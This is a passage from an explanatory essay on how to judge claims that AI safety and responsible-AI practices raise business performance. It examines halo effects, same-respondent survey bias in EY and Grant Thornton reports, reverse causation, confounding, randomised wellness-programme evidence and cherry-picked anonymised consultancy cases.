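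*Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortunes Most Admired Companies* (Brown and Perry, 1994) found that earlier financial results heavily influenced the ratings, and proposed a way to remove that influence. Such adjustments usually involve predicting each company's rating from its past financial results and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. If a company's finances predict a rating of 6.5 and it gets 7, its adjusted score is +0.5. But if good management produced the profits, the adjustment also removes some of the rating that the company earned through good management.

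The halo's strength can also change over time. Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011), in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, repeated the analysis with newer ratings and found a far weaker relationship. Readers therefore can't dismiss every reputation ranking as a reflection of profits, and need to check how closely each one follows past results.

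Rosenzweig shows the same error in business journalism. Fortune ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, after results slumped, Michael Dell removed the chief executive, and commentators blamed complacency and hubris. Yet Dell's managers had known since the late 1990s that their lead in personal computers would not last, and they had expanded into storage, printers and televisions. The charge of complacency would have been fairer if they had stayed out of new products, but if they had moved into consulting and failed, the press would presumably have called them arrogant. Cisco's reputation for managing acquisitions and looking after customers collapsed in the same way when the technology bubble burst, though the company had hardly changed.

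Rosenzweig's remedy, which he calls data independence, is to take information about a firm's practices only from sources that its results have not influenced. This rules out much of the press coverage and many of the retrospective interviews behind the management bestsellers. Collecting more of the same material doesn't help. Random errors by executives roughly cancel out in a survey of 1,000 people, but if executives at successful firms all overrate their firms' practices, a survey of 10,000 will produce the same wrong answer as a smaller one and make it look more certain.

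Some facts are fairly safe from the halo because they are on record. Rosenzweig gives the turnover of top managers and the share of a company that its board owns as examples. For an AI developer, the equivalents would be the date on which it set up a testing team, the number of days each model spent in testing, and the number of launches that the team stopped. Words like "responsible" and "trusted" are as vague as "customer-focused", and a rater who isn't sure what they mean will fall back on the general impression. (PwC's "trust halo" is something else, a gain in value that its simulation assumed.)

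The halo effect can also lower a developer's rating after a failure. Suppose two developers test their models equally thoroughly, and one has a serious accident through bad luck. People who rate the two afterwards will probably describe the unlucky developer's testing as careless. A study based on those ratings would find that careless testing leads to accidents, even though both developers' testing was equally thorough.

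### When one person answers both questions

Many surveys ask a single executive both which safety practices the company has and how well the company is doing. Anything that pushes both answers in the same direction will make the practices and the success look related. Researchers call this common method bias, and Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues describe several causes in *Common Method Bias* (2024). People in a good mood see everything more favourably. People also like to sound consistent and look good, and their answers reflect their own theories about what leads to what. An executive who has read a few consultancies' reports on responsible AI may already believe that safety practices pay off, which is the theory the survey is supposed to test.

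To estimate the size of the bias, Podsakoff and colleagues collected 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier ones. For pairs of desirable qualities, such as job satisfaction and good performance, the correlation was on average 1.65 times as large when one person rated both as when different people did. A correlation of 0.20 with different raters would become 0.33 with a single rater. The ratio varied from about 1.1 at the 20th percentile to 2.2 at the 80th. Asking the two questions at different times helped less. In a second set of correlations, pairs of desirable qualities had correlations 1.21 times as large when researchers measured both on the same occasion as when they measured them at different times.

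Some researchers think that others have exaggerated this problem, and one critic suggested it might be an urban legend. Correlations between separate sources may also be lower simply because the second person knows less, and the bias can sometimes shrink a real relationship instead of inflating it. Most of this research is about employees and their managers, so dividing a consultancy's figure by 1.65 would be a mistake. But the research is a good reason to ask, of any survey, whether the same person supplied both measures.

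### The EY survey

In EY's Responsible AI Pulse survey of October 2025, the same person reported both a company's responsible AI measures and its business results. EY sent an anonymous online questionnaire to senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and 975 answered. All of them had some responsibility for AI, so they were partly assessing their own work. On average, their companies had seven of the ten responsible AI measures that EY asked about. AI had improved revenue growth according to 54% of the executives, and 48% said it had produced cost savings. Executives whose companies had real-time monitoring were 34% more likely than the others to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings.

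The 34% therefore compares two shares of executives and doesn't draw on company accounts. Anonymity may have made the executives more candid, but it also means that outsiders can't check their answers against their companies' published revenue. The companies had seven of the ten measures in place on average, so the survey compares well-governed companies with slightly less governed ones and provides little evidence about companies with no governance at all. "Real-time monitoring" could describe anything from a dashboard that an engineer glances at to a team with the authority to switch a system off.

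EY's wording became stronger within a week. In the headline of its global announcement on 8 October, EY called governance "linked to better business outcomes". In the headline of its UK release on 14 October, it said that governance "boosts business performance", and in the text it said that British respondents with an oversight committee had "reported 35% more revenue growth". Taken literally, this means their revenue grew by, say, 13.5% where others' grew by 10%. It more likely means that a larger share of them reported some improvement, as in the global figure. Only 100 of the respondents were British.

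Even EY's chief innovation officer, Joe Depa, was cautious about revenue. Sterling's *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* quotes an email in which Depa said that companies were putting their efficiency gains into doing more work, "not necessarily into cutting costs or driving immediate revenue". If the gains are slow to reach revenue, executives asked whether AI has improved revenue growth will often be relying on an impression.

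EY also asked the executives to match five AI-related risks with the right controls, and only 12% got all five right. The figure was 11% for chief risk officers and 6% for chief executives. These results cast some doubt on the executives' descriptions of their own companies' controls, but less than it might seem, because someone with a 65% chance of getting each match right will get all five right only about 12% of the time (0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12). An executive can also know that a committee exists without knowing which control suits which risk.

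EY's full report, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, doesn't show whether companies with more of the ten measures lost less money. Its closest comparison uses a different list, of "correct controls". Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had an average of 4.5 out of 10 of these controls in place, while those that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. Companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles also reported 30% fewer risks.

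These figures are closer to a safety outcome than revenue is, and they suggest that controls help. But the same executives reported both the losses and the controls. After losing $10 million, an executive may decide that the controls were poor, as commentators did with Dell's strategy. Other errors would hide a benefit from controls. A company that suffers a large loss may respond by adding controls, and a company that monitors its systems closely may discover losses that others miss. Without records from before the losses, nobody can tell whether these errors outweigh the first.

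### How optimists could produce the 34%

An invented example shows how a survey like EY's could find a large effect where none exists. Half of 1,000 respondents are optimists, of whom 80% say that their company has real-time monitoring and 75% say that its revenue growth has improved. In the other half, 45% report monitoring and 33% report improved growth. Within each half, the two answers are unrelated, so an optimist is as likely to report improved growth without monitoring as with it.

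| | Report monitoring | Report no monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 400 | 100 |
| Optimists who report growth | 300 | 75 |
| Other respondents | 225 | 275 |
| Other respondents who report growth | about 74 | about 91 |
| Share of the whole column that reports growth | 59.9% | 44.2% |

Companies with monitoring appear about 35% more likely to grow (59.9 / 44.2 ≈ 1.35), and 54% of all respondents report growth. Both numbers are almost the same as EY's, even though monitoring has no effect in the example. Companies with monitoring report growth more often because a larger share of their respondents are optimists (400 out of 625, compared with 100 out of 375).

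When optimists make up half the sample, the size of the false difference follows from a short formula:

difference in reported growth = (optimists' lead in reporting monitoring × optimists' lead in reporting growth) / (4 × share with monitoring × share without)

The difference here is (0.35 × 0.42) / (4 × 0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.157, or 15.7 percentage points. Because the formula multiplies the two leads, halving both cuts the difference to a quarter. Companies with monitoring would then appear only about 8% more likely to grow. Optimism has to be strong to account for all of EY's figure, though weaker optimism could account for part of it.

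The cost savings are harder to explain this way. To reproduce EY's 65% with the same answers about monitoring, optimists would have to report savings about 78% of the time and everyone else about 18%. That gap is very wide for a difference in temperament, so something else probably contributed, whether a real benefit of monitoring or another difference between the companies.

The example shows only what could have produced EY's figure. EY didn't measure its respondents' optimism, and monitoring may well have helped some of the companies. But a reader can't tell from the 34% alone whether monitoring raises revenue or optimistic executives say yes to more survey questions.

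### The Grant Thornton survey

Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) draws on the accounting and consulting firm's survey of 950 business leaders in February and March 2026. Among organisations with fully integrated AI, 58% reported revenue growth from AI, compared with 15% of those still piloting it. The report attributes this difference to accountability, and one of its headings is "Governance delivers performance".

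But the comparison groups companies by their stage of AI use, not by their governance. As with McKinsey's figure, the extent of AI use is a likely confounder, because a company that uses AI throughout its business has more chances to earn from it, whatever its governance.

Optimism alone is unlikely to explain this result. If the two stages were equally common and half the respondents were optimists, 85% of the optimists would have to describe their AI as fully integrated and 67% would have to report growth, compared with 15% and 6% of the rest. Few groups of executives differ that much in outlook. The difference in how much AI the companies use is a simpler explanation.

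Grant Thornton's evidence on governance itself is more vulnerable to the halo effect. In organisations with fully integrated AI, 74% of leaders were very confident that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, against 7% in organisations still piloting. A leader who thinks that AI is going well will probably feel confident about an audit too. Later in the report, Grant Thornton uses these answers to claim that the first group is "10 times more likely to pass an independent governance audit", although nobody had audited either group. The notes to its press release explain that "audit" is used only as a concept, that the answers are respondents' perceptions, and that readers should not take the correlations as evidence of causation. In the same release, Tom Puthiyamadam, one of the firm's managing partners, says that many teams can't measure the impact of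 their AI, so it is hard to know what their leaders based their reports of revenue growth on.

Answers to the survey also varied widely with the respondent's job. Among chief information and technology officers, 39% said their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7% of chief operating officers. The people who install the technology seem to be much more optimistic about it than the people who have to run the business with it. A survey with only one respondent per company can't show which view is right.

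### How to keep success out of the rating

The simplest protection is to rate the practice before the results are known. If Staw had asked his students about their teamwork first and given them the false news afterwards, the news could not have changed their answers. A researcher could score each developer's published safety policy in the month it appears and compare the scores with revenue two years later. This works less well for firms that are already famous, because their earlier success can colour a rating of their current policy.

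For those firms, the raters should not know whose policy they are reading. An assistant can remove the firm's name, products, customers and revenue from its testing records before passing them to the raters. Raters who follow the industry may still recognise a firm from its style or methods, so the researcher should ask them to guess which firm it is. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. Any reader of a glowing description of a company can apply a rough version of this test, suggested by Rosenzweig, by asking what they would think of the company's culture if they didn't know how it was performing.

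Using separate sources for the practice and the outcome protects against the same-respondent problem, and the figures from Podsakoff and colleagues suggest that it helps more than measuring them on separate dates. But a second executive from the same company is only a partial improvement, since both executives know whether the company is doing well. Outsiders can know it too, as Fortune's ratings show. Records are better sources, such as the monitoring system's logs for the practice and audited accounts for the outcome. For a company like those in EY's survey, total revenue may be too broad a measure, because AI might affect only a small part of it. The accounts for a single product line would be more informative if the company were willing to share them.

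Confidentiality needn't prevent this. A survey firm could ask respondents for permission to link their answers to their company's accounts, have an outside body do the matching, and publish only the totals. A survey that can't link answers could instead ask about something monitoring shouldn't affect, such as whether the company's offices have become more pleasant. If executives at companies with monitoring were also 34% more likely to report nicer offices, optimism would be the likely explanation. Logs are also dated, unlike executives' memories, so a researcher can see whether a company began monitoring before or after its revenue started to grow.

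## Ask whether growth came first, or both had another cause

Dated records matter because a firm's growth can pay for its safety work. If developers hire testing teams after their sales double, an outsider looking a year later will find that the fast-growing developers have testing teams. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect (growth) produced the supposed cause (safety spending). In a one-off survey like EY's, a company that began monitoring after its revenue rose would count in favour of monitoring, just like a company that began monitoring first.

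### When profits pay for good conduct

Management researchers met the same problem when they studied corporate social performance (how a company treats its employees, customers, neighbours and the environment). *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link* (Waddock and Graves, 1997) offers two explanations for why well-behaved companies might be more profitable. The slack-resources theory is that profitable companies have money to spare and spend some of it on good conduct. The good-management theory is that attention to employees, customers and communities improves a company's results, for example by raising morale.

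Waddock and Graves tested whether profits lead to better social performance and whether better social performance leads to profits. They studied 469 large American companies, using an independent firm's ratings of each company on eight social issues. Companies with higher profits in 1989 had better ratings in 1990. Companies with better ratings in 1990 also had higher profits in 1991, on two of the three measures of profit. Waddock and Graves concluded that causation may run in both directions, in a "virtuous circle".

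The second result is weaker than it looks, because profitable companies tend to stay profitable. A company that earned a lot in 1989 could spend some of the money on earning a good rating in 1990, and still earn a lot in 1991 for the original reasons. If the rating had no effect at all, its link with later profits would be roughly

correlation of rating with later profits = correlation of earlier profits with rating × correlation of earlier profits with later profits

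With invented correlations of 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 0.14, which would be statistically significant in a sample of 469 companies. Waddock and Graves adjusted the 1991 profits for each company's size, debt and industry, but not for its earlier profits, so they couldn't rule those out as the explanation.

They also acknowledged that some companies might only be posturing, and that good social performance might be the same thing as good management. Zhao and Murrell's *Revisiting the corporate social performance-financial performance link* repeated the analysis with more companies over a longer period and found that the results might not hold in other samples. *Slack-resources hypothesis* adds that researchers have paid less attention to the idea that money leads to good conduct, although it may explain the link equally well.

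### Put a date on both

To check for reverse causation, a reader needs to know when the practice began and when growth picked up. The practice's start date should be the day it began to affect decisions, because a developer may announce a safety board in January but not let it review a launch until September.

The next step is to compare how the firms were growing before some of them adopted the safety practice. Suppose that developers that began independent testing in January 2025 grew by 60% that year, while other developers grew by 40%. If the same two groups had grown by 55% and 35% in 2024, the 20-point difference existed before testing began and did not widen afterward, so it would not suggest that testing helped. If both groups had grown by 35% in 2024, the difference appeared only after testing began and would be much stronger evidence of a benefit.

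Dates can still mislead, because firms plan ahead. A developer that expects its next model to sell well may hire testers six months before the launch. The testers then arrive before the revenue, even though the developer hired them because it expected that revenue.

Regression to the mean can also make a single earlier year a poor baseline. A firm that normally grows by 30% a year might have a serious accident and grow by only 5%, then set up an oversight committee and grow by 30% again the next year. Someone who compared only the years just before and just after the change would credit the committee with 25 points of growth, most of which might have returned anyway. Several years of figures would show that the 5% was unusual.

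### A wellness programme that seemed to save money

Even when a practice clearly preceded growth, the firms that chose it may already have differed from those that didn't. This is self-selection, a form of selection bias in which the people or firms under study choose their own group. Researchers usually can't tell how large the resulting error is because they don't know the practice's true effect. Economists in Illinois could measure the error because they ran a randomised experiment on a workplace wellness programme, then analysed the same programme as if there had been no randomisation.

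Employers buy wellness programmes partly because they expect to save money. A widely cited 2010 analysis combined earlier studies and found that medical costs fell by $3.27 for every dollar spent. Most of the earlier research compared employees who took part with employees who didn't.

Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois to join their study, and 4,834 joined by completing a survey. The researchers then offered 3,300 of them, chosen at random, a place in a two-year programme. The other 1,534 could not take part. The programme consisted of a health screening, an online questionnaire about habits, and classes on subjects such as tai chi and managing chronic disease. Employees got paid time off to attend and earned cash rewards. In the first year, 56% of those offered a place took part, which the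 researchers defined as completing both the screening and the questionnaire.

Before the programme began, these participants were already spending $115 a month less on medical care than the employees who ignored the offer, a large difference when the average was $479. They also went to the gym more often and were more likely to have run in a local race. But they had taken more sick leave and were less likely to work over 50 hours a week, so self-selection didn't make them look better in every way.

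For the randomised estimate, the researchers compared everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't, including the people who ignored the offer. A lottery makes two large groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. They then divided the difference between the groups by the share who took part. For example, employees with an offer visited the gym on 0.062 fewer days a year than the others, so the estimated effect of taking part was −0.062 / 0.56, or about −0.1 days a year.

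| Outcome in the first year | Participants compared with non-participants | Randomised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $18 higher |
| Days at the campus gym per year | 3.5 more | 0.1 fewer |
| Share who ran in the local race | 5.9 points higher | 0.3 points higher |
| Share who left their job | 8.0 points lower | 2.2 points lower |

Every difference in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. A company selling the programme could have truthfully reported from the middle column that participants cost about $1,650 less a year, exercised more and were less likely to leave, even though the programme may have caused none of this.

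The $18 figure is imprecise and on its own doesn't rule out a fairly large saving. With adjustments that reduced the noise, the researchers could rule out 94 of 112 earlier estimates (84%) of the effect on medical spending and absence. After 30 months they still found no significant effect on spending or productivity.

Self-selection probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement with earlier research, because Jones and colleagues could also rule out 21 of 22 estimates from earlier randomised trials. They suggest that publication bias contributed, and estimate that a study without a statistically significant result was only a third as likely to be published as one that found a significant saving. A consultancy that publishes only its most impressive percentages would create the same bias.

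Comparing participants with non-participants can also hide a real effect. Employees who were offered the program were 5.7 points more likely than the control group to believe that management made health and safety a priority. Within the group offered the program, participants and non-participants gave almost the same answers, probably because even those who ignored the invitation had received it. A safety practice that changes a whole company could be equally hard to detect by comparing its teams.

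Another trial randomised whole worksites, which is closer to what a study of firms would need. Song and Baicker, who had both worked on the 2010 analysis, introduced a programme at 20 of 160 worksites of BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retailer. *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019) reports that after 18 months, 69.8% of employees at those sites said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9% elsewhere. More of them also said they were managing their weight. Both improvements were self-reported, and the programme had no significant effect on clinical measures such as blood pressure, on medical spending, or on absence and job performance. The results after three years were similar, according to SHRM's *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value* (2021).

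In Harvard Medical School's *Do Wellness Programs Work?*, Baicker pointed out that selection can happen twice. Firms that choose to have a wellness programme may already employ more health-conscious people, and the employees who join may differ from those who don't. The same applies to AI safety practices. A well-run bank is more likely to set up a review of its AI systems, and its teams with the most polished systems may be the first to volunteer. The reviewed systems will then do better even if the reviewers never find a fault.

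A practice that changes nobody's behaviour can still be profitable if it attracts people who would cost the organisation less anyway. Jones and colleagues calculated that their programme would have covered its costs if it had raised the share of employees resembling its participants by 4.3 percentage points, because such employees have lower medical bills. They found no sign that the programme helped to keep employees and couldn't test whether it would have helped to recruit them. A developer might use its safety practices to attract careful customers who cause few problems. It would then earn more without having made any customer more careful.

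### What could raise both safety spending and growth

At least four confounders could produce a link between safety and growth at AI firms, the most obvious being funding. A developer that raises $1 billion can buy more computing power, which improves its models and its sales, and can also hire safety researchers. A rival that failed to raise money will have less computing power and fewer safety researchers. A researcher would need to compare developers that raised similar sums at about the same time to see whether safety has a separate effect on growth.

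The quality of a developer's models can have the same effect. A more capable model sells better, but it may also be more dangerous and so need more testing, as Anthropic decided about its Mythos-class model. The developer with the best model could then earn the most and spend the most on testing, even though its customers were paying for capability.

Customers in regulated industries, such as banks, may demand evidence of testing before they sign a contract. A developer that sells to banks will then test more than one that sells to hobbyists. If banks are also increasing their AI budgets faster than hobbyists are, the developer that sells to banks will grow faster. Some of that growth may be a return on testing, if the banks would have refused to buy without it, but the rest comes from selling to customers whose budgets are growing faster.

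The effect of good management is harder to isolate. Managers who insist on careful testing may also hire well, meet deadlines and listen to customers. Their firm will grow faster than a badly run rival, and it may be impossible to say how much the testing contributed. A badly run firm that copied only the testing might gain very little.

Confounders can also make safety look less profitable than it is. A firm that uses AI to give medical advice needs more safety work than one that uses it to recommend films, and it may grow more slowly because hospitals take longer to make purchases. Comparing the two firms would then link more safety work with slower growth, even if safety work helped the medical firm grow.

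### What control variables leave out

Researchers usually deal with confounders by adding control variables, which are characteristics they hold constant in the analysis. To control for size, they in effect compare large firms with large firms and small firms with small ones, then average the differences. This works for size if they have measured it well. Controls don't account for a confounder the researchers haven't measured, unless it rises and falls with one they have.

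The Illinois study shows how much error can remain after adding controls. Jones and colleagues knew each employee's earlier medical spending, age, sex, race, salary, type of job and answers to dozens of survey questions, and used a statistical procedure to choose the most useful controls. Few studies of firms have data this detailed. With these controls, the apparent saving among participants fell from $137 to $104 a month. But the randomised estimate rose from $18 to $52 in extra spending, so the gap between the two methods stayed at about $155. The controls worked better for gym visits, where the gap shrank from 3.6 days a year to 1.4.

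The researchers had controlled for past medical spending, so the participants must have differed from the rest in some other way. Perhaps they had different expectations about the months ahead, since somebody expecting surgery in October is unlikely to sign up for tai chi in September. The founders of an AI company also know things about its prospects that outsiders can't measure. Matching each firm with a similar one has the same weakness, because firms can be matched only on recorded data.

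A control can also remove too much. In *A Look at the Financial-Social Performance Nexus* (1999), Graves and Waddock revisited their question and controlled for the quality of management, using Fortune's ratings of admired companies. Without this control, companies with better social ratings had higher ten-year shareholder returns, with a coefficient (the estimated strength of the link) of 4.87. Adding the control changed that coefficient to −7.38 and reduced the one for return on equity from 6.14 to almost zero.

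Good management could have caused both the profits and the good conduct. But Graves and Waddock warned that Fortune's ratings might mainly measure financial success, which is the halo effect again. If so, controlling for the ratings largely meant controlling for profit, which left little variation in profit for social performance to explain. Their results don't show which interpretation is right.

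Controlling for something that the practice itself changed causes a similar problem. Suppose a lottery assigns independent testing to 100 of 200 developers, and testing helps them win regulated customers. Developers with many regulated customers grow by 40%, and the others by 20%.

| | With testing | Without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with many regulated customers | 60, growing by 40% | 20, growing by 40% |
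| Other developers | 40, growing by 20% | 80, growing by 20% |
| Average growth of all 100 | 32% | 24% |

Testing raises growth by 8 points, and because of the lottery, a confounder is unlikely to explain the difference. But a researcher who controls for regulated customers removes the route by which testing raises growth. They would compare 40% with 40% and 20% with 20%, and wrongly conclude that testing has no effect.

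Regulated customers, such as banks, can be a confounder if they arrived before testing began, or a result of testing if they arrived afterward. Controlling for each developer's regulated customers in the year before testing began removes the advantage of developers that already sold to banks, while still counting the banks that testing brought in later.

Controlling for model quality can also hide a benefit of testing. If testers find that a model invents legal cases and the developer fixes the fault before release, testing has improved the model. A researcher who controls for quality at launch will not credit testing with the extra sales from that fix.

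## Decide how much weight an anonymised case can bear

Consultancies often publish accounts that withhold the firm's name. These anonymised cases may be honest and useful, but without the name, outsiders can't look up the firm's sales, find out when it set up its testing team, or ask a former employee what else changed that year.

### An airline and a financial firm

Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues describe two anonymised cases in their article for PwC. Its main results come from simulated companies, so these cases are its only accounts of particular real organisations. In one, a major airline brought its risk managers together with senior business and technology leaders to plan its use of AI. They chose to use generative AI only for internal productivity tools, and ruled out anything that could affect the safety of passengers or employees. According to the article, this decision directed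 investment towards valuable projects and sped up development.

The other story concerns "one financial services organisation we know". It had governed AI through both its ordinary product process and a separate set of oversight procedures, which caused confusion and delays. It then moved all the AI requirements into the product process and gave its developers templates and examples. Development sped up, and teams followed the oversight rules more reliably.

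Neither story includes a date or a figure, so "accelerated" could mean that a product launched two days or a year sooner. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues also don't say whether either organisation was a client of PwC, or who judged that development had become faster. Three months later, PwC's *How Responsible AI can create measurable value* (2025) retold the airline's story without the claim about faster development and left out the financial firm. The second article is much shorter, so PwC may only have been saving space. But because the airline is unnamed, readers can't ask it whether it really developed its tools faster.

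Without names, a reader can't check:

- whether the firm exists as described, or whether the writer changed details or combined several firms into one;
- how many other firms adopted the same practice and did badly;
- whether two stories are about the same firm (the financial organisation could be the unnamed bank in Bates and Henderson's article for PwC a year later, or a different one);
- what else changed at the firm, such as a new head of engineering or a better AI model.

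Even if both stories are true, they support less than they seem to. The financial firm replaced two overlapping sets of procedures with one, so its story compares two forms of oversight and doesn't show how fast the firm would have worked with none. The airline reduced its risk by giving up some uses of AI. Whether that made money depends partly on what the abandoned projects would have earned, which the article doesn't estimate.

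### Why a firm might not want its name printed

A firm that describes a failure of its AI in public may attract lawsuits and lose customers. The description may also create security risks. For example, if a bank explains which kind of fraud its monitoring missed, criminals may try it on other banks.

Anonymity can also make people more candid. *The Tumult over Transparency*, by Pratt, Kaplan and Whittington, points out that employees may tell researchers unflattering things about their organisation, and that their superiors could punish them for it. Without a promise of confidentiality, researchers would struggle to find enough participants, and those they found would be more tempted to say whatever made them look good.

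The US Securities and Exchange Commission allows investment advisers to advertise a testimonial without naming the person who gave it. In the Federal Register's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the commission cites privacy and adds that investors may give an unnamed testimonial less weight. But the adviser must disclose whether the person is a client, whether the adviser paid for the testimonial, and whether the person has any material conflict of interest. A consultancy could disclose the same three facts about an anonymised case without identifying the firm.

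### What masking costs

Ethnographers, who study people by spending long periods among them, have long debated masking, which means hiding or distorting information that would identify a person, place or organisation. Jerolmack and Murphy (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemmas and Social Scientific Trade-offs of Masking in Ethnography*, accept that researchers often have good reasons for some masking but argue that it should no longer be the default. They write that masking can make a case look more universal than it is and that it prevents other researchers from returning to the same place to check the findings.

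*Ethnographic Masking in an Era of Data Transparency*, a published conversation between the sociologists Murphy and Jerolmack, discusses Charles Bosk's well-known study of how a hospital trained its surgeons. Bosk changed the gender of one trainee to protect her identity, and almost 30 years later he revealed that she had been the only woman in the group. Until then, readers could not ask whether her gender affected how the hospital treated her, a question Bosk had also overlooked at the time. A consultancy could make the same mistake by describing an insurer as a bank when a rule that applies only to insurers explained the result. Leaving out a detail is safer than changing it, because readers then know that something is missing.

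Masking also makes later research harder. Jerolmack was studying how gas drilling had changed Williamsport, a town in Pennsylvania, and found an ethnography of the area written just before the drilling began. It would have been an ideal baseline, but its author had disguised the local leaders, events and organisations. Eric Klinenberg's book about a deadly heatwave gave the victims false names but identified the city as Chicago and named the two neighbourhoods it compared. Other researchers could therefore test his explanation with data from the rest of the city. Similarly, a consultancy could hide employees' names but name their firm.

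Masking doesn't always protect people. Nancy Scheper-Hughes disguised an Irish village and its inhabitants, but a reporter identified the village, and its residents easily worked out who was who. Some people would also rather be named. When Jerolmack let the participants in one of his books choose, only one asked for anonymity. He concludes that researchers should name people and places unless they have an ethical reason not to. Murphy prefers to decide each case with the participants. A firm whose AI has failed has more to lose from being named than most of the people in Jerolmack's book, so its refusal to be named is only weak evidence that it has exaggerated its success.

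Aguinis and Solarino (2019), in *Transparency and replicability in qualitative research*, examined 52 articles from the *Strategic Management Journal* that relied on interviews with senior decision-makers. Two coders scored each article on 12 kinds of openness, from 1 (no information) to 4 (full disclosure). None gave enough detail for another team to repeat the study, whether that team kept the same people and methods or changed one of the two.

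Only 6% of the articles fully explained how the researchers had chosen their participants or cases. Another 6% gave some information about the researchers' relationship with the organisation, and none described it fully. In 19%, the researchers reported whether anything had gone differently from the plan. They may not be entirely to blame for the gaps, since journals sometimes ask authors to cut such details to save space, and an article that leaves them out can still be accurate. But a consultancy's client story usually hasn't been peer reviewed, as these articles had, so its readers have even more need to know how the consultancy chose the client.

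Pratt and colleagues replied that Aguinis and Solarino were applying the wrong standard. Much interview research aims to develop a theory, they argue, and other researchers can test it later by other means. Good interviewers change their questions as they learn, and organisations change too, so researchers should expect different answers when they repeat a study. Removing every identifying detail from a transcript before publishing it would also remove the context that made the interview worth reading. Pratt and colleagues still want researchers to explain why they chose a particular organisation, what they did there and how they reached their conclusions.

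The two sides disagree less about a claim that safety pays. Pratt and colleagues complain that readers sometimes treat this kind of research as if it had tested a theory. A consultancy encourages that misreading when it prints two client stories to support the claim that responsible AI raises revenue. Pratt and colleagues' defence of confidential interviews justifies using a story to suggest how oversight might speed up development, but not as evidence that it usually does.

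### Three success stories from 50 clients

Naming the firms wouldn't solve the problem of selection. Suppose that a consultancy has sold a responsible AI programme to 50 clients. The programme does nothing, but 20% of firms grow strongly in any case. The consultancy wants three success stories for a brochure. The chance that it has at least three to choose from is

1 − (chance of none + chance of exactly one + chance of exactly two) = 1 − (0.00001 + 0.00018 + 0.00109) ≈ 99.9%

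If the programme doubled the rate of strong growth to 40%, the chance of finding three success stories would be almost exactly 100%. If it halved the rate to 10%, the chance would still be about 89%. The consultancy can therefore print the same brochure whether its programme is excellent or useless, and probably even if it does harm.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio:

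likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true / chance of seeing it if the claim is false

A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change anyone's mind. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against it. A reader updates their belief by multiplying the odds they gave the claim beforehand by the ratio.

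The claim is that the programme doubles the rate of strong growth, and the alternative is that it does nothing. The likelihood ratio for the brochure is 1 / 0.9987, or about 1.001. A reader who gave each a 50% chance before reading the brochure should afterwards give the claim a 50.03% chance.

The same three stories would mean more if they came from a consultancy with fewer clients:

| Number of clients | Chance of at least three successes if the programme does nothing | Chance if it doubles the rate | Likelihood ratio |
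|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.4% | 8 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 32.2% | 83.3% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 79.4% | 99.6% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 1.001 |

A consultancy with many clients can find impressive stories more easily than one with few, so its stories are weaker evidence. Readers rarely learn how many clients a consultancy had to choose from.

How the consultancy picks its stories matters just as much. If it had chosen three of its 50 clients at random before anyone knew their results, and all three had then grown strongly, the ratio would be 8 (0.4³ / 0.2³), and our reader's confidence would rise from 50% to about 89%. The brochure could be identical in both cases, apart from one sentence about how the consultancy chose the firms.

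A full count is better still. If 20 of the 50 clients grew strongly, the ratio is about 187 in favour of the programme:

(0.4 / 0.2)²⁰ × (0.6 / 0.8)³⁰ ≈ 187

If only 10 succeeded, the ratio is about 97 to 1 against. With 15 successes it is 1.4, so even a complete count can leave the question open.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) gives a very similar hypothetical example, in which three homeowners say in an advertisement that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150. All three are telling the truth, but fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. The commission would regard the advertisement as deceptive because people will assume that such savings are typical.

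Adding "Results not typical" wouldn't fix it, because when the commission tested that disclaimer and a stronger one in other advertisements, neither did enough to stop people from thinking the results were representative. The commission recommends stating what buyers can generally expect, for example that the average homeowner saves $35 a month. Executives who read consultancy reports may be more sceptical than heat-pump buyers, but a small-print warning about individual results probably won't protect them completely either.

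### What an unnamed case can establish

If an anonymised case is true, it shows that something is possible. One firm that merged its oversight procedures and then launched products sooner is enough to refute the claim that AI oversight always slows development. A case can also suggest a mechanism. The financial firm's products may have been delayed because developers had to satisfy two sets of rules, and another firm can check within a week whether its developers have the same problem. Finally, a case can suggest what to test. A firm with several divisions could merge the procedures in half of them and compare how long each half takes to launch a product.

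American aviation has used unnamed reports in this way since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards to NASA, and in return the FAA, which regulates aviation, gives them limited immunity from penalties. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records more than two million reports by the end of 2023, which led to 7,436 safety alerts. After an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would enlarge a painted "X" that might be hard to see in bad weather and move it closer to the edge of the runway. The airport didn't need to know who had reported the problem, because its staff could check the marking themselves.

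Anonymised cases can't show how often something happens or how large its average effect is. The FAA warns that people should not generally use anonymised incident reports to work out distributions or trends. Many people who see an incident never report it, and for most reports nobody investigates whether the account is accurate. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. An executive's impression that development got faster may be no more accurate, and few firms have comparable records to check it against.

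### How a consultancy could make its cases checkable

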